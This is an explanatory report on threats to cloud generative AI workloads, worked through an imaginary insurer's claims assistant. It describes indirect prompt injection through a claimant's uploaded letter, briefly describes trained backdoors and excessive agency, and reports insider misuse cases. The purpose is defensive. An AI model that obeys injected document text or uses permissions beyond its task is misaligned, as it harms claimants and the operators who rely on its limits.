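# Threats to generative AI workloads in the cloud: insider abuse, supply chain poisoning, over-privilege and data exfiltration

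## What a generative AI workload in the cloud is made of

A generative AI workload is a cloud application together with the model it calls, the data it feeds the model, and the tools, identities and logs around them. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces more text one fragment, or token, at a time. Its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers called weights. Companies use these workloads to answer customers, search their own documents and carry out routine tasks in other systems. The workloads face four main threats: people misuse models they are allowed to use, models or their software arrive compromised, models have more permissions than they need, and prompts, documents and outputs leak.

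Much of what can go wrong in a generative AI workload has little to do with the model. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, treats an LLM system as a set of software components: a user interface, databases, input and output processing, application programming interfaces (APIs, through which one program calls another) and a model. Such a system has the weaknesses of ordinary software as well as some of its own. The review notes that ChatGPT has leaked users' names, email addresses and payment details because of problems in its open-source dependencies.

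An imaginary insurer with 2,000 staff has built an assistant for its claims handlers on a managed model service, which is a cloud provider's interface to models it hosts. Such services include Amazon Bedrock from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure model services. A model gateway, software that routes requests and holds the access keys, sits between the assistant and the service. The assistant can search a document store, look up records in a claims database and send email. The document store holds policy wordings, correspondence, and the letters and repair estimates that claimants upload. The insurer has switched on prompt logging, which keeps a copy of the model's inputs and outputs.

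### Identities, keys and permissions

Identity and access management (IAM) is the part of a cloud platform that checks who is making each request and whether a rule allows that action on that resource. The identity may belong to a person or to software. A service account is an identity for software, with its own credentials and permissions. The most basic credential is an access key, a secret string that works for anyone who holds it until somebody revokes it. A role is safer because the software assumes it for a session and gets credentials that expire.

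The usual rule is least privilege: each identity gets only the permissions its job requires. AWS's *Data protection* guidance for Bedrock applies the rule to individual users and adds multi-factor sign-in. A database can restrict a row to certain users, but AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* describes foundation models (large general-purpose models) as having "no concept of access control" for data in the weights or the prompt. Any filtering therefore has to happen before the text reaches the model. Developers should assume that anyone who reads the answer can learn the contents of any passage in the prompt.

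### One request, from question to log

Suppose a claims handler asks whether a burst-pipe claim is covered and wants the claimant to be sent a list of missing documents. She signs in with her own staff account, so the application can identify her at this point. It may store her question in a chat history.

The application then finds relevant documents and places text from them in the model's input so that the model can answer from it. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In the common design, software has already cut the documents into passages, turned each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and saved both in an index. The application converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and copies their text into the prompt. The index is therefore another store of the insurer's data.

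The data the application can retrieve depends on which identity it uses to search. If it uses its own service account, it can retrieve whatever that account can read, and the handler's narrower permissions apply only if the developers wrote a check for them. Microsoft says its workplace assistant, Copilot, instead shows only material that the individual user already has permission to view.

Next, the application assembles the prompt from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the handler's question, the retrieved passages and a description of the available tools. It sends the prompt to the gateway under its service account, and the gateway calls the model service with its own key or role. The gateway may keep a copy of the traffic, depending on how the insurer set it up. Every prompt and every key passes through the gateway, so compromising it can expose many of them at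 once.

The model service uses IAM to check whether the calling identity may use the requested model. On Bedrock, the model runs in a deployment account owned by AWS, which keeps one such account for each model provider in each Region. AWS copies the provider's software into that account, and the provider cannot access the account or see customers' prompts there. Running a prompt does not change the model's weights. Retention settings determine whether the prompt is stored elsewhere.

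The model relies on the application's code to open a database or send an email. It produces a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies the inputs, such as a claim number. The application's code reads this text, runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. One question from the handler can therefore cause several model calls, each with a longer prompt than the last.

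The tool receives only the identity that the application presents, which may be the service account or authority the user has delegated. AWS describes delegation with OAuth 2.0, a standard under which a user signs in and approves specific, limited rights, such as reading contacts or sending messages. In the insurer's case, the database may record the lookup and the mail system keeps the sent message, each under the identity that made the call.

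The answer returns through the gateway to the handler's screen, and the application may add it to the chat history. Finally, if the customer has turned on the prompt log, which is off by default, Bedrock assumes a service role in the customer's account and writes a record of the call to the customer's own storage. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, the record contains the full request and response, the time, the model, token counts, and the role and session that made the call.

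The request body includes the retrieved passages, so the log gradually becomes a second copy of the insurer's claim files, available to anyone who can read the log. Each record also contains the identity that called Bedrock. If all the handlers' requests go out under one gateway role with an uninformative session name, the log shows only the gateway's identity. To tie a prompt to a person, the developers must include the handler's identity in the session name or the optional metadata field, or match the record against the application's own logs.

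### Three ways to run a model

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under a shared responsibility model. According to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, the split depends on whether the customer rents finished software (software as a service, SaaS), a platform to build on (PaaS) or bare infrastructure (IaaS). For AI, these correspond to a vendor's assistant such as Copilot, a managed model service such as Bedrock, and a downloaded model that the customer runs on rented machines.

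Microsoft's *AI security and Zero Trust* splits an AI system into three layers. The platform layer runs the model. The application layer includes plugins and safety systems. The usage layer covers the people and data involved, including user training, identity and access, and data governance. For Copilot, Microsoft is responsible for the full application stack, including the model's lifecycle. For its Azure platform, it shares responsibility with the customer for model design, tuning and integration.

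AWS had no equivalent document for AI in May 2026, according to the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. AWS's scoping matrix instead sorts projects into five scopes by how much of the model and its data the customer owns, from a public chat application to a model trained from scratch. The insurer's assistant falls in the third scope, an in-house application that calls someone else's model. The matrix is less helpful for a downloaded model that the customer runs unmodified, because owning a model does not determine who patches the machine it runs on. That case falls under the general rule in AWS's *Shared responsibility*, which makes AWS responsible for everything from the host operating system down to the building, and the customer responsible for the guest operating system, the software on it and the firewall settings.

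The table combines these documents, with Copilot and Bedrock as the worked cases.

| | Vendor's assistant (Copilot) | Managed model service (Bedrock) | Downloaded model on rented machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Vendor selects, runs and updates the model | Model provider supplies the model and AWS hosts it; customer evaluates and chooses | Customer obtains, checks, stores and deploys them |
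| **Patches** | Vendor, for the whole application | AWS for the service; customer for its application and gateway | Cloud provider for the host; customer for guest system, model-serving software and libraries |
| **Permissions** | Customer decides who may see which files and which plugins are allowed; vendor enforces | Customer decides who may call models and what the application can reach | Customer, including access to the model's own network address |
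| **Logs** | Vendor stores prompts, responses and citations; customer's administrators can search them | Customer must switch on prompt logging and protect the result | Customer builds the logging |
| **Retention** | Customer sets the policy with the vendor's tools | Customer sets the mode, within limits that each model imposes | Customer |

The permissions row barely changes from left to right. A customer can leave server patching to a vendor, but no vendor can know which of the insurer's staff should see a medical report. Microsoft advises organisations to start with its ready-made assistants because these require the least expertise. Microsoft has a commercial interest in giving this advice, but the table supports the claim that these assistants leave the customer with less work. Customers who use Copilot are still responsible for restricting access to an old folder that half the company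 can open.

A managed service also gives the customer less control over when the model changes. FINOS's *Threats*, a catalogue from a financial-industry open-source foundation, includes "model version drift", in which the provider updates a model and an application tested against the old version fails or becomes insecure. A downloaded model stays the same until the customer replaces it, but the customer also has to notice when the serving software needs a fix. Under AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS is responsible for incidents in the service itself, and the customer is responsible for incidents on the customer's side.

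The retention row is the most likely to go out of date. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that two new Anthropic models were available on Bedrock only to customers who let Anthropic receive their prompts and outputs, keep them for 30 days and have people review them. For every earlier model on Bedrock, that data had stayed inside AWS. AWS's documentation at the time used similar wording. Analysts at Securosis objected that a single call could turn on sharing for a whole account before its security team had heard of the feature.

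Those terms no longer apply. AWS's *Data retention* now marks the sharing mode as legacy and states that Bedrock does not share content with model providers. Customers choose a mode, from zero retention to retention with human review by AWS, and Bedrock blocks requests to any model that requires more than the customer has allowed. Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 require the review mode, under which AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. For Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that automated checks cover all retained traffic and that AWS staff may look at what the classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days. Some customers can obtain exemptions.

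The insurer's choice of model therefore partly determines how long AWS stores claimants' details. An administrator can forbid every mode except zero retention across the organisation, but this also blocks the models that require retention. The setting applies to one Region at a time. If Bedrock processes a request in another Region, the retained text stays in that Region.

None of this applies to the insurer's own prompt log, which is a separate copy under separate rules. A customer can set retention for a single project only on an endpoint (a network address for the service) named bedrock-mantle, and according to AWS's logging documentation, prompt logging doesn't cover calls through that endpoint. A team that moved there for finer control over retention would lose prompt logging.

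### Instructions and data in one stream

The parts described so far behave much like those of any cloud application, but the prompt does not. The model receives the insurer's instructions, the handler's question and a claimant's letter as one sequence of tokens, even though they have different authors and the insurer has very different reasons to trust them.

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. FINOS distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker interacts with the model, from indirect injection, where the text comes from an outside source that the model ingests. A claimant who never uses the insurer's assistant could attempt indirect injection by including a passage addressed to the assistant in an uploaded letter. If the application retrieves that passage, the text enters the prompt alongside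 the insurer's instructions.

SQL injection is an older, similar problem. An attacker types database commands into a field meant for something like a surname, and a poorly written application inserts them into a query that the database then executes. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they set the structure of the command and the database treats whatever the user typed as a value, even if it looks like a command. This works because a database engine can distinguish commands from values.

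An LLM does not enforce a boundary between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C traces prompt injection to this missing boundary, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The model computes a likely continuation of all the text so far. Developers can label the parts of a prompt, and model makers can train a model to give the system prompt priority, but the labels are themselves tokens and the priority is a learned tendency. No parser reliably separates instructions from other content before the text reaches the model. David C thinks prompt injection may never have the kind of complete fix that SQL injection has. He bases this on how the models work rather than on a measured failure rate, and he accepts that some measures could make attacks harder.

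AWS's scoping matrix compares prompt injection to SQL injection. David C considers that comparison dangerous because it encourages developers to look for a filter that solves the problem. Their practical advice is similar, though. AWS recommends strict authorisation and data filtering before anything reaches the model, and David C recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He describes an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", after the "confused deputy" of older security writing, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The insurer's assistant is authorised to read claims and send email, so the damage from a successful injection depends on how broad those permissions are.

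Responsibility for such an attack is harder to assign than the table suggests. CoSAI divides it among four parties in its example of a customer-service chatbot that exposes personal data after a prompt injection. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting it, and the cloud provider for isolating customers from one another. The application developer is responsible for input checks and data access controls, and the deploying organisation for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot may access. The insurer built its own assistant, so it is both the application developer and the deploying organisation.

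CoSAI says every component should have exactly one accountable party, but its matrix of prompt types lists responsibility for retrieved documents on a managed platform as "Shared". The claimant's letter enters the prompt as a retrieved document, so the insurer should settle in advance, in its contracts and its own design, who checks these documents.

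## The four threat classes and how they map to published lists

Each of the four threats abuses a different kind of trust, which for insider misuse is trust in a person. The insurer has to let its claims handlers use the assistant, and a handler can use that access to look up a neighbour's medical report. An insider is anyone with authorised access, including a contractor or a cloud provider's operator, and the harm may come from carelessness as well as intent.

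In supply chain poisoning, an attacker tampers with a model, dataset or piece of software before the victim adopts it. The victim trusts its origin because the name and publisher look right, and installs it.

Over-privilege abuses trust in a granted permission. An administrator gives an identity more access than its task requires, and the rest of the system accepts whatever that identity does. If the assistant's service account can delete claims as well as read them, the database will delete a claim without checking why the assistant asked.

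Data exfiltration abuses trust in a boundary by moving data outside it without authorisation. The insurer relies on its document store, prompt log and internal network to keep claimants' details inside.

### One incident can belong to every class

The four classes describe different aspects of an incident, so they can overlap. An insider is an actor, supply chain poisoning is a route in, over-privilege is a condition and exfiltration is an outcome. An incident would belong to all four classes if a contractor added a tampered plugin to the insurer's assistant, and the plugin ran under a service account that could read the whole claims database and copied the records to an outside server.

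That makes incidents hard to count. A statistic such as "a third of incidents involve over-privilege" depends on whether the person counting gave each incident one label or several and, if only one, how they chose it. Over-privilege also exists before any attack and may never lead to one, so a survey of permissions and a survey of breaches will give very different figures for it.

The classes also leave out some threats. One is prompt injection, such as when a claimant hides instructions in an uploaded letter. The attacker is an outsider, the insurer's software is intact, and the permissions may be right for the job. The harm may be a wrongly approved payment, with no data leaving. Another is runaway consumption, where an attacker or a malfunctioning agent makes so many expensive model calls that the service fails or the bill becomes enormous. A third is false output, which can occur without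 an attack. For example, the assistant may tell a handler that a policy excludes burst pipes when it covers them.

LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials to run models on someone else's account, does not fit neatly into the four classes. The thief is not an insider, but the cloud platform treats anyone with the stolen credentials as the authorised user, so many of the controls against insider abuse also apply.

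The four classes are a poor tool for ranking risks or counting incidents, but they are still useful for dividing up work. Managers and access reviewers oversee what staff may do, and whoever approves new software checks where components come from. Cloud administrators set permissions, and the people responsible for data and networks monitor the boundaries. Over-privilege isn't an attack, but it deserves its own class because an administrator can find and remove an unnecessary permission without knowing who might have exploited it.

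### Six published lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of software risks. It released its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* in early August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). A separate list, from December 2025, covers agentic applications, in which a model chooses tools, keeps memory between sessions and triggers actions in other systems. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by Invicti, a security testing vendor, the LLM list treats the model as a component and the agentic list treats it as an actor. Both lists apply to the insurer's assistant because it answers questions and also sends email.

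MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. It groups techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in or taking data out. ATLAS changes quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques for the October 2025 version, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 for the November one. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. Anyone who maps a system to ATLAS should therefore record the version. Since October 2025, MITRE has also graded the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means the technique worked in research, "demonstrated" means it worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" means a real attacker used it.

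The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks called AI 100-2. Its March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks partly by what the attacker wants to damage: a system's availability, its integrity or people's privacy. For generative models it adds misuse, meaning attempts to get harmful output. NIST's diagram of attacks on generative AI leaves out supply chain attacks, and Cisco explains that these are not a violation specific to a model. The four-class scheme has the same difficulty, because a supply chain attack is a way into a system and so doesn't fit in a list of attackers' aims.

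The catalogue from FINOS contains ten threats specific to generative AI and imports another 13 from its general cloud catalogue.

STRIDE, a Microsoft method, is much older than today's language models. Its name stands for six kinds of threat:

- **Spoofing:** pretending to be another user or system.
- **Tampering:** changing data or code without authority.
- **Repudiation:** denying an action when no record can prove it.
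- **Information disclosure:** exposing data to people who should not see it.
- **Denial of service:** making a system unavailable.
- **Elevation of privilege:** gaining rights one should not have.

An analyst draws the system as a diagram of processes, data stores, data flows and outside parties, then works through the kinds of threat that apply to each element. For a data store, one such threat is information disclosure.

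The table places entries from each list under the nearest class. Numbers in brackets are OWASP's ranks.

| List | Insider misuse | Supply chain poisoning | Over-privilege | Data exfiltration | Outside all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OWASP LLM list, 2026** | No entry; careless pasting of data comes under Sensitive Information Disclosure (2) | Supply Chain (4); Data and Model Poisoning (5) | Excessive Agency (3) | Sensitive Information Disclosure (2); Hidden Context Exposure (8); Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (9); part of Improper Output Handling (10) | Prompt Injection (1); Unbounded Consumption (6); Misinformation (7) |
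| **OWASP agentic list, December 2025** | No entry | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (4) | Tool Misuse and Exploitation (2); Identity and Privilege Abuse (3) | No entry; a possible result of most of the others | Agent Goal Hijack (1); Unexpected Code Execution (5); Memory and Context Poisoning (6); Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (7); Cascading Failures (8); Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (9); Rogue Agents (10) |
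| **MITRE ATLAS** | Valid Accounts, in part | AI Supply Chain Compromise | No entry for the condition; Privilege Escalation is the nearest tactic | Exfiltration tactic; LLM Data Leakage | LLM Prompt Injection; AI Agent Context Poisoning |
| **NIST AI 100-2** | Misuse, in part | Supply chain attacks; poisoning | No entry for the condition | Privacy attacks | Direct and indirect prompt injection; availability attacks |
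| **FINOS** | No entry | Model Tampering; Data Poisoning | Unintended Action by a Model-Based Agent | Sensitive Information Disclosure; interception in transit; unauthorised reading of logs | Prompt Injection; Insecure / Unreliable Model Output; Model Overreliance; exhausted resources |
| **STRIDE** | Repudiation, in part | Tampering | Elevation of privilege, in part | Information disclosure | Denial of service; spoofing |

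In OWASP's terms, hidden context is everything in the prompt that the user does not see, including the system prompt and tool descriptions. Vector and embedding weaknesses are faults in the index that RAG searches. Improper output handling means passing a model's output to other software without checking it. It counts partly as exfiltration because some programs automatically fetch any link in the output, and the link can carry data out.

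These placements are judgements. An appendix to OWASP's 2026 document maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and the agentic list, but according to Invicti the nine do not include STRIDE, the FINOS catalogue or AI 100-2.

Of the four threat classes, insider abuse has the fewest matching entries in the published lists. FINOS's nearest entry covers access granted to unauthorised users, but insiders are authorised. STRIDE's repudiation category concerns the lack of evidence after an insider has acted. The lists mostly describe outside attacks on an application, so a company could work through all ten OWASP risks without asking how its own staff use the assistant.

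Over-privilege fits OWASP's lists better than ATLAS or AI 100-2, because those two catalogue attacks and over-privilege is a condition. The match with OWASP's "excessive agency" is still loose. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a penetration-testing company, divides excessive agency into too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy, and over-privilege covers only the permissions.

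### How OWASP ranked its 2026 list

OWASP based earlier editions of the LLM list entirely on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, it checked that judgement against incident records. ReversingLabs, a software supply chain security company, describes the method, citing the project's founder, Steve Wilson. His team collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to read them. The records of 6,639 incidents (86%) had enough detail to sort into categories.

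The practitioners' vote carried three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter. The project leaders argued that one noisy year of data should not overrule hundreds of practitioners, but that a one-quarter weight was enough to move an entry when the vote and the data differed widely.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Unbounded consumption rose further, from tenth to sixth, although Invicti calls excessive agency's climb the biggest. Supply chain and data poisoning each slipped one place only because excessive agency passed them, so their lower ranks don't show that either risk has shrunk. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, said in comments published by OWASP (2026) that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency.

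Prompt injection stayed first, although it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Even if it came first in the vote, its average rank under the stated weights would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure as the one entry where the vote and the data fully agree. If that means it ranked second in both, its average is 2 and averaging ranks should have put it first. OWASP would then have either combined something other than ranks, such as each entry's share of the vote, or adjusted the order by judgement.

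OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect" in which teams fight injection hard, "so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. This is plausible because companies spend money on stopping injection and a failed attempt usually leaves nothing for a public database to record, but other explanations also fit the low count.

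Public databases may be a bad place to look, because many of them are built around CVEs, entries in a public register of flaws in particular software products. An injection against the insurer's private assistant would not normally get a CVE, because nobody else can install that assistant. In May 2024, Wilson said in an interview reposted by Malware News that CVE descriptions were "not conducive" to recording LLM risks.

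The classifiers may also have filed injections under their consequences. Infosecurity Magazine describes injection as a vector to other harms, including disclosure of sensitive information. A record that a chatbot revealed customers' addresses may omit how somebody got it to do so. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, instead allows several labels for one incident. It also includes research demonstrations and an entry for each attack type in a popular testing tool, so a count of its injections would not be a count of breaches.

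Or attackers may find stolen keys and exposed servers easier to exploit. The incident data cannot separate these explanations from OWASP's. Practitioners could also credit good defences whenever a feared risk produced few incidents, whether or not the defences were responsible. A proper test would compare attempted and successful injections across deployments with stronger and weaker defences, but most of that data is in companies' private logs. Citadelo goes further than OWASP and says that exploitation in production is becoming rarer, but one year's count cannot show a trend.

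Prompt injection's first-place ranking is based mainly on expert judgement. That judgement may well be right, since nobody has a complete fix, but the incident data do not confirm it.

Misinformation has the opposite pattern. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top of the incident record, the widest gap on the list. OWASP interprets this to mean that a wrong answer now often triggers a wrong action in another system. The sources may exaggerate the gap, because a false answer is visible to whoever receives it and a database of AI harms is an obvious place to report one. Even so, misinformation accounts for a large part of the best incident record OWASP has assembled, and it falls outside the four classes.

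### What threat-modelling methods miss

Security teams use threat modelling to find what could go wrong in a particular system, because a ranked list shows only what tends to go wrong in general. STRIDE is the best-known form of threat modelling. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well methods adapted for AI find these threats. They searched the literature in June 2025, narrowed 337 papers to eight and chose three methods. The AI-as-a-Service Framework extends STRIDE. ADMIn organises attacks by whether they target the dataset, the model or the input. ThreatFinderAI is software that draws on ATLAS and OWASP material.

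The researchers applied all three methods to a small company's system, which reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for them. The system runs on Microsoft's cloud and calls OpenAI models through Azure. They analyzed the four processes that use the model and the data flowing in and out of them, then matched the threats each method found to OWASP's 2025 list.

| OWASP category (2025) | AI-as-a-Service Framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
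|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |

The tenth category, vector and embedding weaknesses, did not apply to this system, so the best two methods covered four of nine relevant categories. All three methods missed supply chain and excessive agency.

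Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues attribute the supply chain gap to the methods' notation and threat catalogues, which have no explicit place for third-party libraries or container images (packaged software ready to run). If a library is not on the diagram, the analyst has nothing to attach the threat to. The excessive agency gap probably has a similar cause. A data flow diagram shows that the assistant reads from the claims database, but usually not that the same account could delete every record in it.

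Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated the methods. ThreatFinderAI scored highest throughout, and all three methods got their lowest scores for threats involving people. The researchers want future methods to show who checks a model's output and where staff might rely on it too heavily. The exercise helped the team, and one developer said of data leaking through cloud interfaces that "we wouldn't have caught that on our own".

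The study examined only one system, and the researchers themselves decided which threats matched which OWASP category. The developers rated methods they had only read about. The study did not run unmodified STRIDE, so it does not directly test its abstract's claim that traditional methods are insufficient. It also could not have revealed a gap around insider misuse, because its benchmark was OWASP's list, which has no entry for it.

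The results suggest that the insurer should add by hand to the diagram every third-party component, every permission each service account holds, and the person who acts on each answer.

### New risks or old cloud faults

Security specialists disagree about how much of this is new. OWASP says that traditional application security practices "are no longer sufficient" for generative AI. Cunningham and Dotter argue more mildly that traditional models remain essential but do not fully capture the ways to attack AI.

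Prompt injection is the best evidence that some of these threats are new. Wilson told ReversingLabs that when the LLM list began, it seemed comparable to SQL injection, which developers could largely avoid with enough care. He now considers prompt injection unavoidable. Backdoors are behaviours trained into a model that appear only when a chosen trigger is present. They are also hard to fit into older practice, because a reviewer can't read a model's weights line by line as they would a library's source code.

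Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, argues more broadly in the same article that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent produces it afresh on every run, whereas a conventional program stays the same after people review it. He concludes that the industry should rely less on gates and approvals and more on fast feedback, and that agents need enough freedom to repair their own faults. The observation is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because an account without permission to delete claims cannot delete them, however unpredictable the agent using it is. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells identity software, similarly argues that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is not.

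One argument for treating AI threats as old faults is that many of them come from the cloud around the model. In FINOS's catalogue of threats to generative AI, 13 of the 23 come from its general cloud catalogue. Torkura (2024) wrote in *Exploring the Threat Landscape for AI Cloud Workloads* that most cloud attacks result from misconfigured resources and customers' own mistakes, and that companies commonly keep the data for customising a model in ordinary cloud storage, whose weaknesses attackers already know well. Torkura, who co-founded a cloud security company, also argued that many AI threats need new remedies. MITRE has begun to combine AI security with general cybersecurity. Its researchers have written simulated attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection against a company chatbot, and Cunningham and Dotter report plans to build these into Caldera, MITRE's general tool for simulating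 cyberattacks.

Much of the disagreement disappears if one asks whether a fault would remain after replacing the model with an ordinary program. A stolen key would still work, an overly broad service account would still grant too much access, a prompt log open to the whole company would still expose claimants' details, and a tampered software library would still run its hidden code. These are old faults, and conventional security already has remedies for them. But the claimant's letter would become harmless, because an ordinary program would store it without following the instructions inside, and a backdoor in the weights would disappear along with the weights.

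Some old faults become more dangerous when a program uses a model. An ordinary program with an unnecessary permission to delete records will use it only if somebody wrote code that deletes records. A model can call any tool the developers have given it, in combinations they never planned, and a stranger's text can influence which one it calls. Data leaks also become harder to block. A filter can stop a message containing an insurance policy number, but the model may describe the claimant in words that the filter's patterns don't match.

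Nobody has measured how much harm comes from each side. OWASP's incident record can't show this, because it draws on vulnerability databases that over-represent flaws in published software. The split still helps with planning, because the insurer's cloud team can correct a service account or close a log with tools it already has, while protection against the claimant's letter has to be designed into the assistant.

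## Insiders who misuse models they are allowed to use

The insurer's own staff can do harm while every part of the assistant works as designed. Their accounts are valid and the cloud platform accepts their requests, so access checks alone cannot distinguish misuse from legitimate work. Insiders may paste confidential material into a personal AI account, use an approved assistant to find files that too many people can open, or use the company's model account for forbidden work. Administrators can also read or alter other people's prompts. An outsider with stolen credentials can do much the same, but the remedy in that case starts with the credentials.

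Many companies rely on data loss prevention (DLP) software to detect when staff take data. Traditional DLP monitors email, file transfers and web uploads, and compares their contents with known patterns, word lists and fingerprints of sensitive documents. It can catch a claims handler who emails a claims file to her personal account, but it misses much of the misuse described here.

### Pasting into a personal account

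Suppose a claims handler needs a summary of a medical report before a meeting, so she pastes the report into her personal ChatGPT account on her work laptop. This is shadow AI, the use of AI services at work that the employer has not approved or cannot see.

The insurer's prompt log has no record of the request, because it never passed through the insurer's gateway. Network records show that the laptop connected to the service and roughly how much it sent, but they include the text only if the insurer decrypts web traffic or runs monitoring software in the browser. The provider has the full text under the handler's personal account, and she can delete the conversation before anyone at work notices, as Harmonic Security's *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026) points out. If she uses her own phone, the insurer has no record at all.

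DLP works poorly here because no file moves, and the pasted text no longer carries its file name or confidentiality label. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) adds that people share information in snippets and screenshots over the course of a conversation, and each piece may look harmless.

The company's terms may not apply even when an employee signs in with a work email address. Akamai's chart of browser data from LayerX, a security company it bought, shows that 14.4% of AI conversations under corporate identities ran on personal subscriptions.

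Some employees leak data without pasting anything, because AI browser extensions can collect the contents of pages they visit, including internal ones. According to Kiteworks' *Shadow AI Surges as Top Insider Threat*, Verizon found unauthorised AI extensions on the browsers of more than 15% of users at the average company.

### Finding files that too many people can open

The insurer also gives staff a general workplace assistant that searches company files with each user's own permissions. Years ago, a manager saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder that all 2,000 employees can open. Hardly anyone knew it was there. When an employee asks the assistant what her colleagues earn, it finds the spreadsheet and summarises it.

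An AI assistant breaks no access rule when it retrieves a file that an employee already had permission to open, but the employee no longer needs to know the file's name or location. Security specialists call the underlying problem of overly broad file access "oversharing".

Investigators have better evidence here than in the personal-account case. Copilot, for example, stores prompts and citations that show what the employee asked and which file supplied the answer. But the misuse is hard to notice. The file system records a permitted read, with no failed attempts to raise suspicion, and DLP detects no transfer because the spreadsheet stays where it was.

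Correcting the folder's permissions works better than watching for suspicious questions, but the company first has to know which files are sensitive. In a survey of 3,120 security and IT managers reported by Fortune (2026), only 39% of companies could fully classify their data. Backslash Security's *The 2026 SANS AI Survey* reports that 63% of practitioners could not see where AI was running or what it could reach. The training organisation SANS polled 536 people for that survey, and Backslash, which sells security software, was a sponsor.

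### Forbidden work on the company's account

An analyst with legitimate access to the insurer's model gateway might use it for an unauthorized purpose, such as writing software for a side business or producing convincing fake repair invoices. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* lists two milder examples from a report by DTEX, which sells insider-monitoring software: staff used AI browsers to generate sexual content and to help with torrenting.

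This case leaves the fullest record of the four if the insurer has switched on prompt logging and the gateway passes on the analyst's identity. DLP will detect little, because it looks for the company's secrets going out and the analyst is typing in his own material. The insurer is more likely to notice an unusual bill or usage unrelated to his job. The cloud provider's abuse checks may also flag the traffic.

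### Administrators who read or alter prompts

Some administrators need access to the prompt log to fix faults. The log holds claimants' details and whatever employees typed into the assistant, which may include complaints about a manager. A curious administrator can read it in the cloud console without moving a file across the company's boundary, so DLP has nothing to inspect.

The evidence is in the cloud platform's audit trail, which is separate from the prompt log. On AWS, this trail records changes to settings by default, but records reads of individual stored files only if the customer turns that on. Without that setting, the insurer might learn that somebody had changed the prompt log's permissions but not who had read the log.

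An administrator can also change the system prompt, for example by adding an instruction to describe a friend's repair firm as reliable. This affects every later answer without altering any claim file. Full prompt logs include the instructions in force at the time of each request, so the insurer can date the change by comparing requests from different days. The insurer also needs a version history of the system prompt to learn who made the change.

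The administrator who can alter the assistant should not be able to delete these records. The insurer can send copies to a separate account that other people control and require a second person to approve changes to the system prompt.

### An upload with permission

Companies usually cite an early case from 2023, when Samsung engineers pasted source code into ChatGPT. A more recent case involved the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government networks. In January 2026, Politico reported that its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were sensitive but not classified. SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT* says they were marked "for official use only" and that the uploads triggered several automated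 warnings.

CISA blocked ChatGPT by default, but Gottumukkala had an exception. A spokeswoman told MeriTalk that he had permission to use it "with DHS controls in place" and called the use "short-term and limited". DHS is the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. The dates are in dispute. He reportedly last used the tool in mid-July, but Politico put some of the warnings in early August.

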